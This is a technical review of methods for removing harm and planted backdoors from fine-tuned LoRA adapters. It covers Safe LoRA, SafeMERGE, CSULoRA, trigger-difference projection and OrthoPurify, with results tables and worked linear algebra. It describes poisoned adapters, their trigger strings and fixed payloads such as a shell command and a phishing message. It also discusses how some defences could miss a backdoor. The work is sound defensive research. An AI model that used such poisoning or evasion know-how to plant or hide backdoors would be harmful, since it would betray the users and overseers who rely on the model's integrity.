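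The summary adapters are a better test. On Llama-2, Hsu and colleagues set τ at 0.35, which selected seven of the 64 adapted matrices. Editing those seven removed most of the added harmfulness and lowered summary quality by less than one percentage point. Llama-3 needed edits to about a third of its matrices, which they attribute to its weaker alignment. On Gemma, the edited model still failed to refuse 32% of the prohibited requests, down from 93% before editing.

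They edited more matrices when the training data contained more harmful examples. With 30% harmful data, they edited 18 matrices, and harmfulness fell from 3.46 to 1.23. With 50%, they edited 34, and it fell from 3.92 to 1.31. If each case required a different threshold, a user who had not seen the training data could not have chosen it.

Other researchers have had mixed results with Safe LoRA. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on 19,000 ordinary instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones, then applied Safe LoRA with τ = 0.5, the default in its released code. On Gemma-3-4B, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse fell from 48.9% to 4.0%, with no loss of utility. On Llama-3.2-3B, it rose slightly, from 60.6% to 62.1%. They also tried τ = 0.35, which selected very few matrices and made almost no difference.

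*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports modest gains on Mistral-7B. Safety scores in four test categories rose from 9–21 to 24–31 (higher is safer). The experiments took the aligned weights from Zephyr-7B, another model built on Mistral-7B, because Mistral's own chat model gave poor results. The thresholds τ were 0.85 and 0.95. A value of τ that works for one model evidently does not carry over to another, and a defender needs a strongly aligned model to compute V.

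### Does it work by shrinking the adapter?

Because the fast form depends on V's scale, it may succeed simply by shrinking most of the adapter's update to nearly zero. For a square V, the average multiplier in the fast form equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries (both are 0.82 in the 3-by-3 example). Language-model weights are mostly a few hundredths or smaller, and the difference between a pretrained checkpoint and its chat version is smaller still. If the entries of a 4,096-by-4,096 V had a root-mean-square size of 0.001, the average multiplier would also be 0.001, and CΔW would be close to zero in most directions.

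We can therefore reasonably infer that Safe LoRA works partly by switching off the matrices it selects, though Hsu and colleagues do not claim this. The inference fits their results with harmful-only data, where the edited models behaved like the base model. It also fits an experiment in which they fine-tuned all of Llama-2's weights on the harmful examples and applied C to the entire change. The edited model answered 3.03% of prohibited requests without refusing, the same percentage as the original model.

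The algebra doesn't settle the matter. V's strongest directions get much larger multipliers than the average. If V's entries are typically 0.001, the largest multiplier could be anywhere up to about 4, so an update concentrated in those directions could survive or even grow. The exact form does not depend on V's scale, so its apparent success also needs another explanation. Setting the same seven matrices to zero and comparing the results would be a direct test, but Hsu and colleagues' comparisons do not include it.

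### Merging, softening or deleting the selected matrices

Later methods keep the idea of treating some matrices differently but change either the selection or the edit. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep Safe LoRA's similarity test with the fast form of C. When a matrix falls below the threshold, they mix its update with the matching one from a second adapter, which they trained to refuse harmful requests:

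ΔW_merged = αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe.

Here α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not the constant in the adapter's configuration file. Candidate safe adapters were trained on between 100 and 2,500 examples, and the least harmful one was kept. A defender does this once per base model and can reuse the result for any adapter. The best thresholds were between 0.6 and 0.8, and the method merged between 28 and 34 matrices.

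Djuhera and colleagues compared the two methods on four chat models, using adapters trained on harmless mathematics or medical questions. The table shows results for the mathematics adapters. To measure harmful answers, they gave each model a set of dangerous requests and calculated the share of responses that a separate safety model flagged.

| Model | Harmful answers: base | Adapter | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE | Accuracy: adapter | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
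|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 74.4% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 78.4% |

SafeMERGE produced fewer harmful answers than Safe LoRA on all four models, and also on the medical adapters. Its accuracy was higher on every model except Qwen-2. But on three of the four models in the table, SafeMERGE also made the model safer than it was with no adapter. Removing damage from an adapter cannot do that, so at least some of the gain comes from the extra refusal training in the safe adapter.

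When Djuhera and colleagues, in the same study, selected matrices by the distance between ΔW and CΔW instead of by cosine similarity, the accuracy of the Llama-3.1 adapter fell from 78.2% to 42.1%. They point out that distance does not separate how much an update changes the model from whether the change is unsafe. If C shrinks almost everything, the distance is roughly the size of ΔW, so the rule selects the largest updates, which are likely to carry much of the skill.

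Marchenko Breneur and colleagues replaced the edit itself. CSULoRA builds true projectors from V's strongest directions, keeping enough of them to account for 95% of V's squared size. It does this for both input and output directions, which splits every update into four blocks: inside the subspace on both sides, inside on the output side only, inside on the input side only, and outside on both. The method keeps the fully inside block and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ), where

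λ = (squared size of the block) / (squared size of the fully inside block + 5% of the total).

Suppose the fully inside block accounts for 10% of an update's squared size and each of the others for 30%. Then λ = 0.30/0.15 = 2, and the method keeps a third of each outside block. If almost the entire update lies in a single outside block, λ approaches 20 and the method keeps about 5% of that block. The method requires no threshold, and rescaling V or the adapter does not change the multipliers.

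On the Llama-3.2-3B adapter that Safe LoRA failed to repair, CSULoRA reduced unrefused harmful requests from 60.6% to 1.7%. Instruction-following accuracy fell from 83.0% to 79.2%, still above the base model's 73.6%. On Gemma-3-4B, 1.4% of harmful requests went unrefused after the edit, and accuracy rose slightly. The measure only counts refusal phrases, so it doesn't show whether an answer is harmful. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call their subspace only a proxy, which may be incomplete or include directions unrelated to safety.

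*Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) instead deletes entire updates. It measures how far each update lies from its projection and prunes the matrices with the largest gaps, assuming that a large gap indicates misalignment. In tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, both models failed to refuse more than half of harmful requests after this pruning.

*S³LoRA* (Ao, Ehsan and Ramchurn, workshop paper, August 2026) does not use the pretrained checkpoint. It scores each adapted matrix by multiplying three quantities: the size of its update, the share of the update outside the main input directions of the original weights, and how concentrated the adapted matrix's strength is in its largest singular value. It then deletes the ten updates with the highest scores.

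| Adapter | Measure | Unedited | Safe LoRA | S³LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, dialogue summaries | Unrefused harmful requests | 20.2% | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| | Harmfulness (1 to 5) | 3.14 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| | Summary quality | 35.4 | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | Unrefused harmful requests | 25.3% | 7.5% | 5.1% |
| | Harmfulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| | Answer quality | 24.7 | 24.2 | 25.3 |

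Quality in both cases is measured by word overlap with reference answers. The two methods differ only slightly, and Safe LoRA had a slightly lower harmfulness score on the Alpaca adapter. Still, if deleting ten updates works as well as multiplying some of them by C, the alignment matrix may not contribute much.

Ao and colleagues also ran the control missing from *Safe LoRA*, comparing their choice of matrices with a random choice on an adapter that plans tasks for AI agents. The unedited adapter had a harmfulness score of 2.41. Deleting the ten updates their method scored highest lowered this to 1.38, while deleting ten random ones achieved most of that reduction, lowering it to 1.56. Deleting only five random updates gave 1.12, the lowest score in the comparison. Deleting 20 random updates left the score at 2.41, which suggests that the measurements are noisy.

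This planning test is also an odd way to evaluate a repair method, because the adapter had not made the model more harmful by this measure. The Llama-2 base model scored 2.42 without the adapter and about the same with it.

### The dispute over safety subspaces

All methods that use V assume that alignment training affects particular directions and that those directions concern safety more than other skills. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* and concluded that it is wrong.

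They used true projectors built from the strongest directions of V. V arguably mixes safety with everything else that turns a text predictor into a chat model, so they also built projectors from models they had trained only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on math problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data. As controls, they used random selections of V's directions and directions from random matrices.

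V's strongest directions do not appear to be specific to safety, because the subspace they span captured the same share of useful updates as of harmful ones. Keeping only the part of an update inside the subspace preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, for both math skill and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on the model.

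The experiment with mixed data is closest to sanitizing. On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning raised math accuracy from 0.74 to 0.81 and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96. Filtering out half of the directions, chosen using V, lowered accuracy to 0.75 and harmfulness to 1.60. Filtering with random directions instead gave the same accuracy but lower harmfulness, 1.48. Projecting single layers also failed to separate harm from math skill.

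They also looked for a safety subspace by measuring how much the main directions of different updates overlap. Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so a shared safety subspace should make their updates overlap strongly. Instead, the greatest overlap was between the harmful and math updates. A similar comparison of the models' activations found no separate region for harmful prompts, though other research has found single refusal directions in activations.

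Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained LoRA adapters only on refusals of harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of one set of jailbreak prompts fell from 40.1% to 7.8%, while the score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 70.4 to 69.5. They explain this by the main input directions of the safety update being nearly perpendicular to those of the original weights. The highest similarities were typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 when they trained all the weights. Adapters for finance and code overlapped more with the original weights and reduced general ability more.

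The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the original model. Ponkshe and colleagues examined whether harmful changes differ from useful ones within a single adapter, which is what a defender needs to know. A harmful update could be just as perpendicular to the original weights as a safety update. Low similarity is also expected in such large spaces. Among 64 pairs of random directions with 4,096 entries each, the highest similarity is usually around 0.04.

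*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a few directions govern safety behavior and infers that a low-rank update is enough to make a model safe. That may well be true, but it concerns adding safety rather than removing harmful changes from an adapter. A small update can teach a model to refuse even if no subspace contains all the harmful changes and none of the useful ones.

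Ponkshe and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they measured usefulness only by math and no finite set of experiments can rule out every subspace. Their claim that safety gains always come with a proportional loss of skill is also hard to reconcile with CSULoRA, which removed nearly all of the harm and kept most of the skill. A few harmful examples may produce a more fragile change than thousands of useful ones, so that weakening the adapter in almost any way removes the harm first. The success of random deletion in *S³LoRA* is consistent with this explanation. To test it, researchers could reduce the scale factor β for the entire adapter until it lost as much skill as under CSULoRA, and then compare the remaining harm.

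### What the similarity test would do to a backdoor

None of the experiments above planted a trigger, but the algebra suggests how the similarity test would treat a backdoor.

Case A from the earlier sections, with the update 2·e₁f₁ᵀ + 3·e₂f₂ᵀ, shows two obstacles. Suppose first that the safety-aligned subspace is ideal, containing the task output e₁ but not the payload e₂. A true projection would remove the backdoor and keep the task. But the similarity between the update and its projection is 2/√13, or 0.55, which is above Safe LoRA's default threshold of 0.5, so the defense would leave the matrix unchanged even though the backdoor accounts for 69% of the update's squared size. With a true projector, a threshold of 0.5 selects a matrix for projection only if more than 75% of its squared size lies outside the subspace. A backdoor from a few poisoned examples could account for a far smaller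 share.

The second obstacle is that the subspace may contain the payload. V reflects all the training that made the model a helpful assistant, including training in following instructions and writing code. If the payload is a shell command, as in Fu and Gao's adapter, its output directions could easily be among those that alignment training strengthened. Projection would then preserve the backdoor no matter how low the similarity was.

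Merging is no more selective. With α = 0.7, a value Djuhera and colleagues used for Qwen-2, a merged matrix still produces 70% of its original payload when the trigger appears, plus the safe adapter's contribution. Matrices that pass the test are not merged, so they produce their full payload.

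## Can a backdoor be projected away without knowing its trigger?

A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without knowing its trigger by removing one output direction from each adapted matrix. Fu and Gao chose these directions using harmless suffixes such as "thank you", and the attack success rate fell to zero in their main tests. But the method does not locate the backdoor. Without the trigger, it nearly amounts to deleting the strongest output direction of B, which disables the backdoor if it lies in that direction but can otherwise delete the useful skill.

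### How trigger-difference projection works

The method, trigger-difference projection, measures how the adapter's output changes when a prompt gains a suffix. It has five steps:

1. Run 12 clean instructions through the model with the adapter attached. At each adapted matrix, record the adapter's own output, BAz, where z is the input to that matrix averaged over the prompt's tokens.
2. Add each of six suffixes to each instruction, run the 72 new prompts and record the same outputs.
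3. For each matrix, subtract the output without the suffix from the output with it. Then subtract the mean of the 72 differences from each of them.
4. Compute the SVD of the 72 results and take the unit vector u along which they vary most.
5. Replace B with (I − uuᵀ)B and leave A unchanged.

Here I is the identity matrix, and uuᵀ picks out the part of an output that lies along u. After the edit, the adapter cannot add anything along u to that layer's output, whatever the input. The default is to remove one direction completely, but a defender can also remove several, or only part of one. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, running the 84 prompts took 3.8 seconds on a laptop graphics card, and computing and applying the edits took another second.

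If one of the suffixes is the trigger, some of the differences contain the backdoor's contribution, and u should point largely toward the payload. It is less obvious why the method should work when none of the suffixes is the trigger.

### The differences lie in B's column space

Let z be the input to a matrix without the suffix and z′ the input with it. The difference in the adapter's output is

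BAz′ − BAz = B[A(z′ − z)] = Ba,

where a = A(z′ − z) is a list of only r numbers. The difference is therefore a weighted sum of B's r columns, whatever the suffix was. The mean difference is also such a sum, and so is u.

This narrows the search considerably, because a rank-8 adapter can change a matrix's output in at most eight independent directions, while many matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B have outputs with 896 entries. On average, only 8/896 (0.9%) of a random direction's squared length would lie inside B's column space. The attack success rate was 60.4% before any edit and 72.9% after random directions were projected out. Projecting out a direction computed from the adapter's own outputs always removes part of what the adapter does.

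Defenders who work with a model's full activations lack this advantage. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters by activation steering, which pushes the activations along a chosen direction. A direction built without the trigger, from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect hidden behavior, worked no better than random directions, while one built from the trigger worked better.

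### Why a polite suffix finds B's strongest direction

Fu and Gao explain their trigger-free results with a bound on the angle between Ba and B's strongest output direction. The SVD of B is

B = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + … + sᵣpᵣqᵣᵀ,

with strengths s₁ > s₂ ≥ … ≥ sᵣ. The vector p₁ is B's strongest output direction. Since the q vectors are perpendicular and a has r entries, a can be written as c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + … + cᵣqᵣ. Multiplying by B gives

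Ba = s₁c₁p₁ + s₂c₂p₂ + … + sᵣcᵣpᵣ.

Let θ be the angle between Ba and p₁. If c₁ is not zero, the tangent of θ is the length of the part of Ba perpendicular to p₁, divided by the length of the part along it:

tan θ = √(s₂²c₂² + … + sᵣ²cᵣ²) / (s₁|c₁|) ≤ (s₂/s₁) × √(c₂² + … + cᵣ²) / |c₁|.

The inequality holds because every strength after the first is at most s₂. The last fraction is the tangent of the angle between a and q₁. Multiplying by B therefore shrinks the tangent to at most s₂/s₁ of its earlier value.

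For a single difference, the pull is modest. In the poisoned adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the median s₂/s₁ was 0.67. If a suffix changed all eight coordinates of *a* equally, the angle would shrink from 69° to at most 61°. Fu and Gao measured a median tangent of 1.40 with polite suffixes, which is an angle of 54°.

The SVD in step 4 strengthens the effect because it compares variances, which depend on the squares of the strengths. If the suffixes made the eight coordinates of a vary independently and by the same amount, the variance of the output along each pᵢ would be proportional to sᵢ², and the direction of greatest variance would be p₁. Real suffixes vary the coordinates less evenly, but the median cosine between u and p₁ was still 0.92 with polite suffixes, an angle of 23°. At that angle, projecting out u removes 85% of the squared size of B's strongest component.

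The corresponding cosine was 0.88 when the calibration suffixes included the real trigger, so the polite suffixes gave a direction slightly closer to p₁.

These measured cosines are better evidence than the theory. Fu and Gao found no violations of the tangent bound in 11,880 combinations of matrix and prompt, but the bound follows from algebra and could not have failed. They also derive a bound on the angle between u and p₁ that depends on how the values of a vary. When s₂/s₁ is 0.67, that bound cannot guarantee an angle smaller than 42°, so it does not explain the 23° they observed.

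The explanation also depends on how the adapter's author factored the update into B and A, since some factorings make all of B's strengths equal, leaving B with no strongest direction. Changing the factoring does not change the outputs BAz, u or the edited update, so an attacker gains nothing against the projection by storing the factors differently. But the method can be described as removing B's strongest direction only if the file still has roughly the factors that training produced.

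### What the method removes when the trigger is unknown

In Case A from the earlier sections, e₁ is the task output and e₂ is the payload. Suppose that polite suffixes disturb the task input f₁ and the trigger input f₂ independently and equally. The adapter's output then varies most along e₂ if the backdoor is stronger than the task, and along e₁ if it is weaker. Projecting out that direction therefore removes whichever behavior is stronger, just as deleting the strongest singular direction does.

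A defender who knew the trigger would see it change the output along e₂ even if the task were stronger than the backdoor. Knowing the trigger therefore matters most when the backdoor is weaker.

Projection removes the strongest direction whether it is malicious or useful, so a clean adapter also loses part of what it learned. Even in a poisoned adapter, the direction that carries the backdoor may also carry ordinary behavior. Fu and Gao compared the trigger-difference direction in each matrix with the main direction of the adapter's output on clean prompts. The squared cosine between them averaged 0.55, whereas two random directions in an eight-dimensional space would average 0.125.

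Fu and Gao adapted Kim and colleagues' method to LoRA by removing only the part of u perpendicular to the main clean direction. Keeping the part shared with that direction weakened the defense, leaving an attack success rate of 27.5% on the 240-query test and 33.5% on the 1,000-query test.

Huo and colleagues also correct an adapter's directions. They assume that poisoning distorts these directions relative to the trusted base model, and their method, LoRA-Patch, realigns them layer by layer. In tests on five attacks and three models, it suppressed backdoors better than existing defenses while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. Fu and Gao's version of LoRA-Patch projects u out of B and then strengthens the main clean direction, which reduced the ASR to zero on the 240 queries and to 0.1% on the 1,000.

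### Results on Qwen and InternLM models

Fu and Gao trained poisoned rank-8 adapters for models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran some models at 4-bit precision, which uses less memory. The table gives the ASR before the edit, first with the exact training trigger on 12 instructions, then with 20 suffixes on the same instructions. The last two columns count successful attacks among the resulting 240 queries.

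| Model | Precision | ASR, exact trigger | ASR, 20 suffixes | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16-bit | 100% | 60.4% | 145 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16-bit | 50% | 6.7% | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4-bit | 100% | 34.2% | 82 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit | 100% | 5.4% | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | 100% | 12.9% | 31 | 0 |
| InternLM2.5-1.8B | 4-bit | 100% | 5.4% | 13 | 0 |

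The edit stopped every attack in the table, but it failed on a sixth model, Spark-X2.6-4B. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-3B and InternLM, where only 13 of the 240 queries worked before the edit, 12 of them with the exact trigger. Most of the other queries could not have revealed a surviving backdoor, because their suffixes had not activated it before the edit. If 12 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22% at the 95% confidence level.

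The 240 queries also reuse the calibration instructions, but the 1,000-query test does not. On that test, the edit reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B from 70.3% to zero. This is much stronger evidence, although the queries are not fully independent because each instruction appears 20 times.

All of these backdoors also had fixed payloads, such as the main adapter's shell command or, in another adapter, a phishing message in Chinese. Fixed payloads are easy to count, and the adapter only has to switch on one response. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code would produce a different output for each request, and these tests don't show whether removing one direction would stop it.

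### How much does knowing the trigger help?

Fu and Gao tested four levels of trigger knowledge on a second adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B. It had three triggers, each with its own payload: the comment "/* cf_debug_mode */", the word "hello" and the number "123". The four sets of calibration suffixes were

- all three triggers and three generic strings, such as "# debug",
- only the comment trigger,
- six guessed strings, such as "###", "[ADMIN]" and "// debug", and
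- six polite phrases in Chinese, such as "thank you" and "please".

| Calibration suffixes | ASR, true triggers | ASR, 240 queries | ASR, 1,000 queries | Reduction in the size of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited adapter | 94.4% | 36.3% | 61.8% | – |
| All three triggers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| One trigger | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 19.8% |
| Guessed strings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22.3% |
| Polite phrases | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.9% |

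Knowing the triggers made almost no difference. The polite suffixes test blind calibration best, because one of the guessed strings, "// debug", shares a word with a trigger. Calibrating with polite suffixes also reduced the attack success rate to zero on Qwen2.5-1.5B and InternLM, where the median cosines between u and p₁ were 0.97 and 0.95, higher than on the smallest model.

A single projection could stop all three backdoors partly because the triggers had somewhat similar effects. The cosines between the activation changes they caused ranged from 0.44 to 0.55, so removing one trigger's main effect would also weaken the other two.

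But the result with one trigger suggests that the trigger had little influence on the edit. All 12 differences in that test came from the same suffix, and step 3 subtracts their mean, which is the trigger's average effect, leaving only the variation between instructions. The projection still stopped all but one of the 1,000 attacks, which is easier to explain if B's strengths largely determine u.

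The sizes of the edits support the same conclusion. Polite calibration made B 21.9% smaller, and deleting p₁, which requires no prompts, made it 24.9% smaller. Fu and Gao object that the simpler edit removes more than necessary unless the defender tunes its strength, but they do not argue that it misses the backdoor.

Trigger-free projection therefore resembles a milder form of deleting the strongest singular direction, and it is subject to the same uncertainty about where backdoors lie. Fu and Gao poisoned 4.8% of the training examples for their main adapter, close to the highest rate at which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for payloads in the strongest direction. A more weakly trained backdoor would be a harder test of blind calibration than the one in the table above.

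### Why one shared direction is not enough

Fu and Gao compared computing a separate u for each of the 168 matrices with a simpler edit, in which all matrices with outputs of the same length shared one direction. The simpler edit reduced the ASR on Qwen2.5-0.5B only from 60.4% to 24.2%, or to 9.6% when they made it as large as the separate projections.

The shared directions matched the individual ones poorly. The average cosine was 0.08 for outputs with 128 entries, 0.12 for those with 896 and 0.14 for those with 4,864. Projecting out a direction at a cosine of 0.14 removes only 2% of the squared size of the trigger difference.

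This is not surprising, because outputs of the same length can use different coordinates. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a query matrix and the last matrix of an MLP block both produce 896 numbers. The query numbers help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, while the model adds the MLP numbers directly to the activations that pass to the next layer, so a direction that represents the payload in one output has no particular meaning in the other.

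More surprisingly, such a poor match still stopped more than half of the attacks. This backdoor seems to have been easy to disrupt, as its response to random channel deletion also suggested.

### Editing only some layers

Editing fewer matrices might preserve more of the adapter's skill. Fu and Gao tested this on the same adapter, first by projecting u completely out of the chosen matrices. They then repeated the test with the total edit size held equal across groups, so they projected out only part of u in every group except the attention matrices.

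| Matrices edited | Number | ASR, full projection | ASR, equal-sized edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| All | 168 | 0% | 19.6% |
| MLP only | 72 | 0% | 30.4% |
| Attention only | 96 | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Layers 0–7 (early) | 56 | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Layers 8–15 (middle) | 56 | 54.2% | 66.7% |
| Layers 16–23 (late) | 56 | 0% | 12.5% |

An edit's size here means the size of the part it removes from B, relative to B. The full projection across all matrices is a large edit, removing a part 58.7% as large as B. The remaining B is only 19.0% smaller than the original because the removed part is perpendicular to it, so the squares of their sizes add up to the square of the original size. The equal-sized edits each removed a part 21.5% as large as B.

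Editing only the early layers made the backdoor fire more often, both at reduced strength and with full projection. Editing only the middle layers made it fire more often at reduced strength, but full projection there lowered the ASR slightly. Fu and Gao also report that editing only the early or middle layers could make the payload appear without any trigger. Its rate on clean inputs rose from 8.3% to 66.7%, which would be a rise from one prompt to eight on their 12-prompt suite.

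They suggest that changing the early layers disrupts the model's normal handling of instructions, while the late layers can still produce the memorized payload. That fits the late-layer results, where editing a third of the matrices stopped the attack completely. The increases are less certain because all 240 queries come from the same 12 instructions. A rise from 60.4% to 70.8% is 25 more successes among those queries.

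Other work suggests that backdoors are not located mainly in the attention matrices. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, found that removing the poisoned updates to attention did not disable backdoors. Fu and Gao's attention-only edit was also weak, although their full projection in the MLP matrices was a much larger edit. In a fairer comparison, between edits of equal size, the MLP edit still did better, at 30.4% against 46.2% for the attention edit.

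Editing all layers at full strength is the safer choice for a defender who doesn't know the trigger, although late layers look like the best target for the smallest edit. Projecting out u completely in layers 16 to 23 made B only 8.9% smaller, less than half the reduction from editing every layer. But Fu and Gao identified those layers by running triggered queries on one adapter. Without the trigger, a defender could not tell whether a partial edit had removed the backdoor, missed it or made it worse.

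### Projecting both the input and output sides

Trigger-difference projection changes what the adapter can write but not what it can detect. A still contains the rows that respond to the trigger. In October 2026, Li and Kim proposed a dual-end null-space projection that edits both sides. In Fu and Gao's account, it replaces the update with

ΔW′ = (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ),

where the columns of U are output directions to remove and the columns of V are input directions. Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors. Software can make the edit by storing (I − UUᵀ)B in place of B and A(I − VVᵀ) in place of A. The adapter then ignores any part of its input that lies along V and writes nothing along U.

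Case B shows what the input side can add. Its update is 2·e₁f₁ᵀ + 3·b f₂ᵀ, where the payload b lies halfway between the task output e₁ and the perpendicular direction e₂. Suppose the defender has correctly identified both the payload direction b and the trigger's input direction f₂:

| Edit | Output for an ordinary prompt | Output for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2e₁ | 3b |
| Output side only | e₁ − e₂ | 0 |
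| Input side only | 2e₁ | 0 |
| Both sides | e₁ − e₂ | 0 |

Removing b damages the task because the task output overlaps with the payload, but removing f₂ does not, because ordinary prompts never use that input direction. Editing both sides is more cautious, since the output projection would also stop a second trigger trained with the same payload, even if the defender had found only the first. In this example, editing both sides damages the task as much as the output projection alone.

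The input direction to remove is harder to choose without the trigger. On the output side, every difference lies in the span of B's few columns, and B's scaling pulls it toward p₁. The input difference z′ − z is not constrained this way, because neither A nor B has yet acted on it at that matrix. A direction measured by adding "thank you" may mostly represent politeness, so removing it may not affect the adapter's response to a trigger.

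Fu and Gao reproduced the dual-end method in two ways, and both reduced the ASR to zero on the poisoned Qwen2.5-0.5B adapter. The first computes the SVD of ΔW and projects out the strongest input and output directions, v₁ and u₁. This is equivalent to deleting the strongest singular component, because projecting out u₁ removes the term σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. The remaining terms have input directions perpendicular to v₁, so also projecting out v₁ changes nothing.

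The second version takes its directions from trigger differences, so the input projection can remove something that the output projection does not. Adding the input projection appears to have little effect on perplexity, which was 23.6 with two-sided projection and 23.3 with output projection alone in Fu and Gao's one-round test. The test could not show whether the input projection helps, because output projection alone had already reduced the ASR on this adapter to zero. Any benefit would have to appear on backdoors that survive output projection, or when someone trains the edited model further.

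## Can comparison with a clean model show which directions to remove?

Comparison with a clean model can show which directions to remove if ordinary training on the same task changes the weights in a predictable way. In the main tests on vision-language models, removing the few directions absent from a clean reference stopped every backdoor with little loss of skill. The evidence for LoRA adapters is much weaker, because even two benign adapters for similar tasks can have little in common. Comparison can also flag a legitimate skill as a backdoor if the reference lacks that skill.

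### How OrthoPurify chooses directions

Projection based on prompt differences tends to remove whatever is strongest in an adapter. OrthoPurify, which Yang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, instead removes what a short clean training run does not produce. The method has five steps for each matrix:

1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the suspect weights to get ΔW, and find its k strongest input directions. The default is k = 10.
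2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained weights on the clean examples for 2 to 16 steps. The result is a "pseudo-benign" reference. Find the k strongest input directions of its update.
3. Compute the principal angles between the two sets of directions.
4. Mark each suspect direction with an angle above 50° as "hijacked", meaning that the backdoor has diverted it from the task.
5. Make the hijacked directions the columns of a matrix D, and replace ΔW with ΔW(I − DDᵀ).

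This is the same edit as the input side of dual-end projection, so on a LoRA adapter it would change only A.

The reference model can be poorly trained because the method uses only its directions. Each training step moves the weights along a gradient, and if the gradients largely agree, their sum soon points the right way, while it is still small. Yang and colleagues show that this works if the average gradient's k-th singular value is clearly larger than the next one. The hijacked directions they found using a reference trained for two steps had a cosine above 0.97 with those they found using a fully trained clean model.

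### Principal angles in two dimensions

Principal angles measure how far one subspace tilts away from another. Two planes that cross share a line, so their first principal angle is 0°, and the second is the angle between the planes.

Case B from the earlier sections shows why this helps. Its update is 2·e₁f₁ᵀ + 3·b f₂ᵀ, where f₁ is the task input, f₂ is the trigger input and the payload b overlaps with the task output e₁. The SVD gives the input directions v₁ = 0.50f₁ + 0.87f₂ and v₂ = 0.87f₁ − 0.50f₂, which both mix task and trigger. Suppose the reference's two strongest input directions are f₁ and f₃, where f₃ is another input that ordinary prompts produce. The dot products are:

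| | f₁ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0.50 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0.87 | 0 |

The singular values of this small table are the cosines of the principal angles. Here they are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0° and 90°. The SVD also gives the combination of v₁ and v₂ for each angle. For 90° it is 0.87v₁ − 0.50v₂, which is f₂, so the comparison has recovered the trigger's input direction even though neither v₁ nor v₂ matched it. Projecting out f₂ removes the backdoor and leaves the task output at 2e₁.

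### Results on vision-language models

Most of these experiments edit the connector between the image encoder and the language model, not a LoRA adapter. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the connector is a small two-layer network, and in Qwen3-VL-8B it also feeds image information into several layers of the language model. Yang and colleagues trained the connectors on 3,000 examples, usually with 10% of them poisoned. The triggers were changes to the image, such as a patch of noise, a faint overlay or a slight warp, and the payload was the phrase "you have been hacked lol".

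For each of the six attacks on LLaVA, most of the angles between the five strongest directions of the poisoned and clean updates were below 30°, and one was above 70°. The two updates' singular values were nearly identical, so a detector that checks only for unusually concentrated updates would have had little evidence of poisoning.

The table averages the results over the six attacks. Caption scores measure similarity to human captions, and question scores measure accuracy.

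| Model and task | ASR: unedited | Fine-Pruning | OrthoPurify | Score: unedited | Fine-Pruning | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | 96.0% | 26.9% | 0% | 120.8 | 125.5 | 126.8 |
| LLaVA, questions | 97.5% | 47.2% | 0% | 72.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 99.1% | 43.7% | 0% | 62.8 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 99.0% | 51.9% | 0% | 84.1 | 85.8 | 83.5 |

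OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to zero in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. The largest loss of skill was on LLaVA's questions, where the score fell from 70.2 to 61.4 for one attack. OrthoPurify used 64 clean examples and took 46 seconds on one GPU for LLaVA, while Fine-Pruning used 1,000 examples and took about half an hour on two GPUs.

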